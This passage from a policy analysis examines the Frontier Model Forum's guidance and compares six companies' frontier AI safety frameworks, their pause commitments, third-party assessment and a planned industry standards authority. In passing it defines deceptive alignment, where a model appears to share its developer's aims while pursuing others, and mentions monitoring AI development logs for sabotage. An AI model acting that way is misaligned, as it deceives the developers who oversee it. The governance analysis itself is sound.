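| Required action | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, with no particular safeguard required | Levels serve mainly as a common language for companies and governments |
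| Person responsible | None; risk governance is out of scope | No designated scorer |

A numerical rating for jailbreaks is a real addition to the Forum's guidance, which had no such measure for safeguards. Its practical effect depends on what each level requires a company to do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so companies can't use the government's criteria to set these requirements. Members could still write the levels into their safety frameworks, for example by requiring a named executive to restrict a model within a day of a critical jailbreak and to have someone outside the company check the score.

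## Whether members' frameworks adopted the shared definitions

All six members of the Forum have safety frameworks, and each covers the five components of the 2024 brief in some form. The companies agree much less on the definitions within those components. Their wording has become more alike in some places since 2025, but European and Californian rules are a more likely cause than the Forum's papers.

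### Six frameworks side by side

The comparison below uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, it uses the 2025 frameworks that METR included in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*. OpenAI may soon replace its version. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

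| Company | Name for a threshold | Risks covered | Who gets help, in the main biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability or usage threshold | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Novices with a basic relevant background |
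| Google DeepMind | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Actors with few resources |
| Microsoft | Tracked capabilities, rated from low to critical | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy | Medium-skilled actors |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Non-specialists |
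| Meta | Outcomes, and the threat scenarios that lead to them | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Actors of low or moderate skill |

The Forum treated CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as settled in 2024, but only Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon cover both in full. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic leave radiological and nuclear weapons out of their main categories. Anthropic's current policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the Forum recorded one in January 2026. Anthropic's models have since been among the best at hacking.

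None of the six companies named its thresholds after "enabling capability", the central term of the Forum's June 2025 report. Some of the differences go beyond naming. Anthropic's usage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model with moderate abilities could therefore cross it when its developer gives it more access. A company that watched only for new capabilities, as the Forum advises, could miss this.

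OpenAI and Microsoft also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft compares it with whatever is available at the time, so the same model could cross OpenAI's biological threshold and stay below Microsoft's.

The origin of the definitions is hard to trace through citations. Anthropic cites none of the Forum's papers in its policy and mentions "industry groups" only as a channel for advocacy. Google DeepMind says its framework was informed by a "broader conversation" about such frameworks, which could mean the Forum, METR or rival companies.

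### What the dates show

If the Forum's November 2024 brief shaped its members' frameworks, the frameworks written afterwards should be closer to the brief than the earlier ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should also have moved closer to the brief when they revised their frameworks.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon followed within about a week. Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February. The companies had accepted a deadline in Seoul, which was the summit in France that opened on 10 February. That deadline explains the timing better than the Forum's brief, which had come out three months earlier.

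The three newcomers' frameworks also differ more than they would if they had followed one template. Microsoft and Amazon included autonomy or automated research, on which the Forum had seen no consensus. Meta left both out and based its framework on outcomes, though the Forum had called capability thresholds current best practice. Microsoft promised to stop both development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk, while Amazon promised only not to deploy. Microsoft's promise is closer to the Seoul text than to the Forum's looser wording.

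The revisions of the three older frameworks moved in both directions.

| Company | Change in the risks covered | Compared with the Forum's 2024 brief |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Widened "biosecurity" to CBRN weapons | Closer |
| Google DeepMind | Added deceptive alignment, then manipulation | Further away |
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion | Closer |
| OpenAI | Narrowed CBRN to biological and chemical weapons | Further away |
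| Anthropic | Narrowed CBRN to chemical and biological weapons | Further away |

Google DeepMind (2024) initially covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In 2025, the company added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. OpenAI (2023) also covered autonomy from the start. The Forum followed its members on autonomy, recognising it as a shared concern only in June 2025.

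The Forum may have drawn its vocabulary from earlier work. Anthropic introduced "Capability Thresholds" as a formal term in its policy on 15 October 2024, about three weeks before the Forum's brief appeared, and Koessler and colleagues had used the term earlier that year.

Even a close match between a company's framework and the brief would be weak evidence that the company adopted the brief's definitions, because the Forum based the brief partly on its members' frameworks. If a company had copied its structure from Anthropic in January 2025 without reading the brief, its framework would still have resembled the brief because both had the same source. The Forum cites four existing frameworks in the brief's footnotes, including one from Magic, which is not a member, and refers readers to METR's comparison for examples of each component.

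Half of the 12 companies in METR's comparison are not Forum members, yet METR found common elements across all 12, including capability thresholds that require new safeguards. A company therefore does not need to be a member to write a framework of this kind. Comparing members with non-members is only a rough test of the Forum's influence, because its papers are public and non-members can read them too.

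Any influence the Forum had in private would also not show up in published texts. Staff from the six companies meet in its workshops, and some of them presumably help write their own company's framework. They could agree on an approach there and use it months before the Forum publishes anything. The dates are therefore evidence against the definitions having come from the papers, but are little help in judging whether they came from the meetings.

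### Common Elements and the example framework

METR is a plausible alternative source because it gave companies both a comparison of existing frameworks and a text to copy. *Common Elements* mainly describes those frameworks, so a company writing its first one could look up how others had handled each element and choose the wording it preferred.

METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the perspective of an imaginary developer and released it into the public domain, so companies can copy it word for word. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and secondarily on *Common Elements*. The Code is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

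For most of its risks, METR gives a level and the safeguards it calls for:

| Risk | Example of a threshold | Some of the required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Identity checks before a user can reach the advanced abilities |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Thousands of hours of red-teaming without finding a universal jailbreak |
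| Automated AI research | The model completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | A safety case that a governance board and an outside organisation approve before internal use |

This comes much closer to answering the four questions than anything the Forum has published, because it includes numbers, a kind of test, an action and a body that must approve. METR also says whether each safeguard has to be in place before training, before the company's own staff use the model, or before release. The Forum's brief did not clearly cover internal use.

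METR warns that its safeguards may not be sufficient and that the Code does not prescribe METR's numerical thresholds. For biology, METR presumes that a model has crossed the threshold if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all added safeguards as a precaution. The threshold therefore rests on three companies' precautionary decisions rather than a score set by METR. METR allows laboratory studies to overturn the presumption, but the trial by Hong and colleagues was too inconclusive to do so.

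### European and Californian rules

The EU Code's influence is easier to trace because some of its content was missing from the Forum's papers. One of the four main risks in the Code, which was published in July 2025, is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The Forum did not include manipulation among its core domains in 2024 or 2025.

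OpenAI had a persuasion category in 2023 and removed it in April 2025, arguing that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, pointing out that the old Critical threshold described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also has risk tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

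| | METR's example, based on the EU Code | OpenAI's governance framework | Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in judging a risk | Identification, analysis, acceptance | Identification, analysis, acceptance | Identification, thresholds, assessment |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | The same four | Cyberattacks and CBRN |
| Name for a level | Risk tier | Risk tier | Capability or risk threshold |
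| Responsibility | A section on who is responsible | A section on who is responsible | No requirement to assign it |

OpenAI (2026) explained that the document shows how the company's practices align with the EU Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) fits a similar pattern. It appeared about two months after the Code and added a threshold for manipulation. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described its assessments as identifying risks, analysing the model's capabilities and deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable, the same three steps in the same order. The company may have had its own reasons for worrying about manipulation. But adding both a new risk and a new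 procedure so soon after the Code is stronger evidence of the Code's influence than any evidence connecting the frameworks to the Forum.

California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". The Forum used that term in the title of its June 2025 report, before the law passed, and may have helped to spread it. The law also requires developers to take account of industry-consensus best practices, which could give the Forum's papers legal weight.

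The legal definitions differ from the ones companies prefer. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Both figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and addresses the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. Each company therefore has one set of rules for regulators and another it wrote for itself, and an outsider has to read both to know what the company will do about a dangerous model.

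### How the promises to pause have changed

The frameworks differ most in what a company must do if its safeguards are not good enough.

| Company | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | To delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| OpenAI | To halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level |
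| Google DeepMind | To release a model at a critical level only after a company body approves the case for its safety |
| Microsoft | To pause development and deployment until safeguards catch up with the risk |
| Amazon | Not to deploy without appropriate safeguards |
| Meta | To stop development at its highest level of risk, and not to release at the level below |

OpenAI's rule is weak because the company decides both when the halt starts and what is enough to end it. It can end the halt by writing down a standard for safeguards. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision made its safeguard requirements stronger and clearer, since safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards. But its 2023 rule set a firmer limit by barring further development above a stated level of remaining risk.

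Anthropic made the biggest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic had promised to pause if it fell behind on those safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise, and what Anthropic must do under the current version depends on its rivals.

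| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
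| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the policy but follows from the others. Commercial pressure to continue would also be greatest in that situation. "Highly capable" refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not trigger either commitment to delay, though Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against biological misuse.

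Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a pause by one leading company would not persuade regulators or competitors to follow.

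*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, disputes that Anthropic had ever really bound itself. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. This is a fair point about the legal force of the old promise, but Anthropic would previously have had to withdraw a commitment publicly before going ahead, and now it often would have none to withdraw.

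Anthropic's new policy is weaker than the old one on stopping, but it requires the company to tell outsiders more, including why it decided not to stop. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

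Google and OpenAI also had clauses about rivals by 2025. Meta's and Microsoft's baselines have a similar effect, because they compare the company's model with existing tools, including competitors' new models. In at least five of the six frameworks, therefore, a rival's release can reduce what the company has to do.

### The first test of the new policy

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the few in any member's framework that includes a number. One way to meet it is for AI to progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. The rate of progress has doubled if the company achieves two years of such gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in a single year.

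This threshold is harder to reach than METR's example, which requires only that researchers work more than twice as fast. Faster researchers may still have to wait for computing power, so doubling their speed does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, saying it had proved difficult to put into practice. The July revision excluded cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. This change did not let Anthropic avoid the threshold for long, though changing a threshold as models approach it invites suspicion. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall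 rate of progress, although it did not think its newest released model had done so.

METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The gap of 0.03 is almost certainly smaller than the error in such an estimate, but the estimate still let METR say how close Anthropic was to the threshold and object that the public report understated the acceleration. Readers cannot check the November decision in the same way because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

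Meeting the threshold called for projects that Anthropic had planned in advance, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its own AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. It did not automatically require a pause. That would also have required either clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level could argue convincingly that catastrophic risk was contained.

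On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, delayed the start of the next model's training by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic probably doesn't have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

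Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one, although Amodei proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. These measures show that a company can be more cautious than its framework requires. But the public can't count on a voluntary delay as it could on a binding one, and Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it.

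### Stricter rules for outside assessors

Members have gone beyond the Forum's advice on third-party assessment. The Forum's 2025 report had no rules on conflicts of interest and left publication to the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who work on the company's premises. The arrangements include disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods, a dispute procedure and terms for publication.

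The companies may have been copying one another. Amodei had proposed evaluators with employee-like access in a September essay, and Anthropic committed to them before OpenAI announced its programme. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices. He has an obvious stake in this account. A White House accord had also encouraged similar steps, so either Anthropic's example or the accord could explain OpenAI's decision, and neither explanation depends on the Forum.

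Anthropic's written rules are also stricter than the Forum's. A reviewer must not have a financial interest in the company, receives a nearly complete version of the risk report, and is asked to publish its comments within 30 days. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A review that the trust requests may be private and may cover only part of the report. Because the November decision was about expected models, it may not yet have required a full review.

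About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review does not assess whether the company's decisions were safe. The Forum's guidance only partly covers this kind of review.

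## How outside experts and governments have received the guidance

Researchers outside the member companies have cited or built on the Forum's papers more often than they have evaluated them, and very few named experts have published an assessment of the guidance itself. Most of the relevant criticism concerns the companies' own frameworks. Governments have treated the Forum mainly as one of many organisations that comment on their drafts.

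### Who cites the papers, and for what

Some researchers use the Forum's definition of a safety framework. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, which compares company frameworks with international standards for managing risk, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) adopt the Forum's description of frameworks as sets of processes. They also cite its observation that frameworks differ in terminology and in how companies carry them out.

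*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the November 2024 brief for the premise that companies use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Other authors rely less on the Forum's papers.

| Work | What the authors took from the Forum | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Ziosi and colleagues | What a safety framework is, and how much frameworks differ | A definition, and evidence about the industry |
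| Pistillo | Capability levels as a stand-in for risk | A concept the argument needs |
| Hong and colleagues, on the laboratory trial | Companies had not agreed what counts as meaningful help to a novice | Evidence about the industry |
| McCaslin and colleagues, on the STREAM standard | The taxonomy of biological tests and the work on reporting | Related work |
| AI Alliance, in advice to the US government | The July 2024 practices for evaluations | A recommendation to build on them |

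Hong and colleagues cite the Forum on a question its members had failed to settle, and Ziosi and colleagues partly do the same. Outsiders evidently find the Forum's papers useful as a record of how far the companies agree.

Two of the five are also not fully independent of the Forum. The Forum helped fund the laboratory trial, and Meta, a Forum member, founded the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open AI development. The Alliance's endorsement was also brief, listing the Forum's evaluation practices among several documents it wanted the government to draw on.

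In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. He was not writing about the Forum, but its guidance also contains few numbers. Five of the Forum's six members, all except Amazon, are listed among the companies that reviewed the report. The Forum itself is not listed, so its members can evidently give their views to such projects without it.

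### Few direct verdicts

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, comes closest to judging the Forum favourably. Pistillo wants companies to replace their separate capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. In the blackout example, a model might have to interpret a wiring diagram, write code for an industrial controller and predict how the grid would respond before it could replace the gang's missing specialist. Developers could test each ability separately and detect the danger early. Official standards bodies would settle the list, but Pistillo suggests that the Forum could first bring the companies to a preliminary consensus.

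This shows confidence in the Forum's ability to bring companies together, but it isn't praise for its papers. The Forum later made partial progress with the five indicator abilities in its 2026 cyber report.

Pistillo also summarises researchers' criticisms of the early frameworks. Researchers said the thresholds were so vague that two observers could disagree about whether a model had crossed one. The UK government had recommended "specific, testable observations" that would lead different observers to the same conclusion. Researchers also said that the frameworks covered too few risks and did not trace how a capability would lead to harm, and that outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its promises or compare it with others. The Forum's June 2025 advice on threat scenarios responded to the criticism about risks and how capabilities lead to harm, but its guidance still does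 little to make thresholds clearer or help outsiders check and compare companies.

Ziosi and colleagues make related criticisms of the five frameworks they examined, all of which belong to Forum members. They found that companies often do not say what they mean by risk, why they chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Established standards, such as the general risk management standard ISO 31000, require an organisation to address such questions. But they also found that several frameworks provide for serious incident reporting and outside testing, which the general standards rarely cover, and that companies can revise a framework much faster than a standards body can revise a standard.

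They found little guidance on how to assign responsibility in companies with different structures. At Anthropic and OpenAI, frontier AI is the main product, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it inside much larger businesses. An officer who reports directly to the chief executive in the first kind of company may be several levels down in the second. The Forum has both kinds among its members and could have described an arrangement for each.

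The remaining direct comments are narrower, such as those from biosecurity experts on the reporting tiers and from Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the channel for sharing jailbreaks. They are too few to show what experts in general think of the guidance.

### What the graded studies measure

Researchers have scored the companies' own conduct and documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. Seven experts graded six companies on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks. A year later, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored only the frameworks.

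| | AI Safety Index, 2024 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What they assessed | Safety practices of six companies, four of them linked to the Forum | Published frameworks of 12 companies |
| Criteria | 42 indicators in six areas | 65 criteria, based on risk management in other dangerous industries |
| Results | C for Anthropic, D+ for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, F for Meta | Between 8% and 35% |
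| Main limitation | A company's grade also reflects matters outside its framework | A well-written framework can score highly even if the company ignores it |

A third group, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposed a rubric in 2024 with seven criteria and grades from A to F. Pistillo mentions it among the sources of low grades, but the rubric is a method for others to apply and does not grade any company.

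None of these researchers graded the Forum's guidance, and a company can write a poor framework after reading good advice, so their results are only indirect evidence of the guidance's quality. The scores also depend on what the graders consider important. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, which counts heavily against frameworks built on capability thresholds, which the Forum prefers.

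Even so, one of their calculations is directly relevant to how the Forum works. A company that copied the best existing practice among the 12 frameworks for every criterion would score 52%.

### Recording practice or raising it

Critics often complain that industry guidance records what companies already do. Defenders usually reply that shared terms have to come before shared standards, because nobody can set a limit on "uplift" while each company measures something different. Ziosi and colleagues give this reply some support, as they consider it normal for a young field to have many in-house terms and welcome a move towards common ones.

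A framework that combined the best of existing practice would still score only 52%, so companies will eventually have to do things that none of them does yet. But that score is 17 percentage points above the best current framework and 44 above the worst. Guidance based on existing practice can therefore improve frameworks a great deal if it recommends that every company adopt the best version of each practice. The Forum gives up most of that gain by letting each company choose.

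The reply about shared terms is also weaker for problems unrelated to terminology. Ziosi and colleagues found that most of the frameworks were unclear about the resources that companies had promised in Seoul, or did not mention them. A company can state how many people work on its evaluations without an agreed definition of uplift.

Some critics want governments to set AI safety rules instead of companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a few developers write their own rules with almost no oversight. Under the proposal, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control,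 and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. A government could probably publish something faster than the Forum has, because it would not have to wait for six companies to agree. It would still be held back, as the Forum has been, by missing evidence, including evidence of how much the ability shown by a given test result adds to the real risk of an attack. But the proposal would at least make someone outside the industry responsible for deciding how to act on weak evidence.

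### What the Forum asked of governments

Three of the Forum's five comments to US government bodies are about specialised subjects: biological and chemical AI models, a planned standard for testing AI systems, and the security of AI agents. The other two comments and its testimony to Congress show more about what the Forum wants from policy.

In its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum responded to draft misuse guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. The Forum welcomed the draft and made four requests.

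| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| State explicitly that developers should assess marginal risk | A search engine may provide the same dangerous information as a model |
| Clarify what counts as relevant outside expertise | Scientists with laboratory experience are best able to judge whether a threat is feasible |
| Warn more clearly about the dangers of publishing test details | Attackers could use them, and models could learn the answers in training |
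| Distinguish a model from the finished system | A product's safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves |

As an exception to the first request, the Forum thought absolute risk might be the better measure for harmful bias, since whether a system discriminates at all matters more than whether it discriminates less than other systems.

The research centre GovAI asked that the guidelines call on developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks as described in the Seoul commitments, and that they recognise capability thresholds as well as risk thresholds. The Forum asked for neither change, although its members had signed the commitments and it published its own brief on frameworks two months later. Most of the Forum's requests would have clarified the guidelines or limited what developers should disclose.

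The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025 and listed greater emphasis on marginal risk among the changes. That matches the Forum's first request, but it is weak evidence that the Forum caused the change, because another federal agency had already defined marginal risk in a report on open-weight models that the Forum quoted in its comment. The AI Alliance said NIST had adopted many of its own recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with the center's earlier advice, including more detail on timing across a model's life.

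The Frontier Model Forum submitted its second comment after a change of administration. Its *Response* (2025) to a request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI risks, lead the development of international standards, and expand national security testing, including test facilities at national laboratories. The Forum argued that the government had weapons knowledge that no company could obtain. Six months earlier it had described itself as an organisation for "safe" AI development, but it now wrote "secure", presumably because the new administration preferred to talk about security.

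The final plan, published in July 2025, contained measures in all three areas. But the government had received more than 10,000 responses, and the Forum's requests were broad enough that many other organisations would have made them too. The Forum was also asking for public spending and leadership, which would have cost its members very little.

The Forum's executive director, Meserole, testified at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that the Forum would not advocate specific policies, but wanted Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create entirely new ones. Meserole also asked for guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and said that companies needed to know when information they volunteered to an agency might become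 public. Meserole called for harder cyber tests as well, because many models now scored too highly on the existing ones.

Meserole's main factual argument was that the latest models' hacking skills followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. This is good evidence of steady progress in programming, but a test capped at 100% cannot show a large jump near the top of its scale. Congress could have drawn a more urgent conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend in cyber tasks.

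None of the three submissions asked the government to set a threshold, name a test or say who is responsible for a release. The Forum has taken a more ambitious approach through formal standards. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, which coordinates voluntary US standards, announced a formal project, INCITS 594, to write a framework for managing frontier AI risks. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to chair a discussion of it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

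The project is open to people from government, universities and civil society as well as industry, so the six companies cannot settle the wording among themselves. It could also address the criticisms by Ziosi and colleagues, who recommend combining the discipline of established standards with the features companies devised for frontier models. The Forum's definitions would be an obvious starting point. But a standard written by consensus can become as vague as an issue brief, and companies can ignore a voluntary standard unless a law, customer or insurer requires it.

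### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the Forum's members are planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that may go further than the Forum has. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

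Li (李) gives a fuller account of that report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Besides its work on testing, incident reporting and auditors, the authority would specify how companies should fulfil their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself, which could duplicate the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Possible scientific advisers included METR founder Beth Barnes, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

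The Forum has published papers on testing and incident reporting, but has done little on auditing or on making sure companies keep their promises. Three of its members, half the total, are building a second organisation to certify auditors, so they seem to have concluded that they need something the Forum's briefs do not provide. The briefs are still useful, because those auditors will need agreed terms. But the three companies would have little reason to build another organisation if publishing good practice were enough to make companies follow it.

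The Forum would have struggled to take on the role itself. According to Li, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta has a seat on the Forum's board and would probably also have opposed giving the Forum similar powers.

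The comparison with FINRA, the brokerage regulator, makes the new plan sound stronger than it is. US law requires firms that trade with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees its rules. An AI authority without government backing would have none of this unless its members granted it by contract, and a company could leave when a decision became too expensive. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy had warned in July, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on such design choices.

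Critics doubt that an industry body can do the job. Stan notes that Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Li reports that someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new organisations that may not solve the problem. The source is anonymous, but the Forum's record supports the remark to some extent.

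Membership is another difficulty, because Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be part of the first round of evaluations, though the authority could extend its standards to them once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, who would have to meet standards they had no part in writing. A smaller group can agree on stricter rules more easily than the Forum's six members can, but anyone it leaves out could release an equally dangerous model without following those rules. That would pressure the three founders to relax their own rules.
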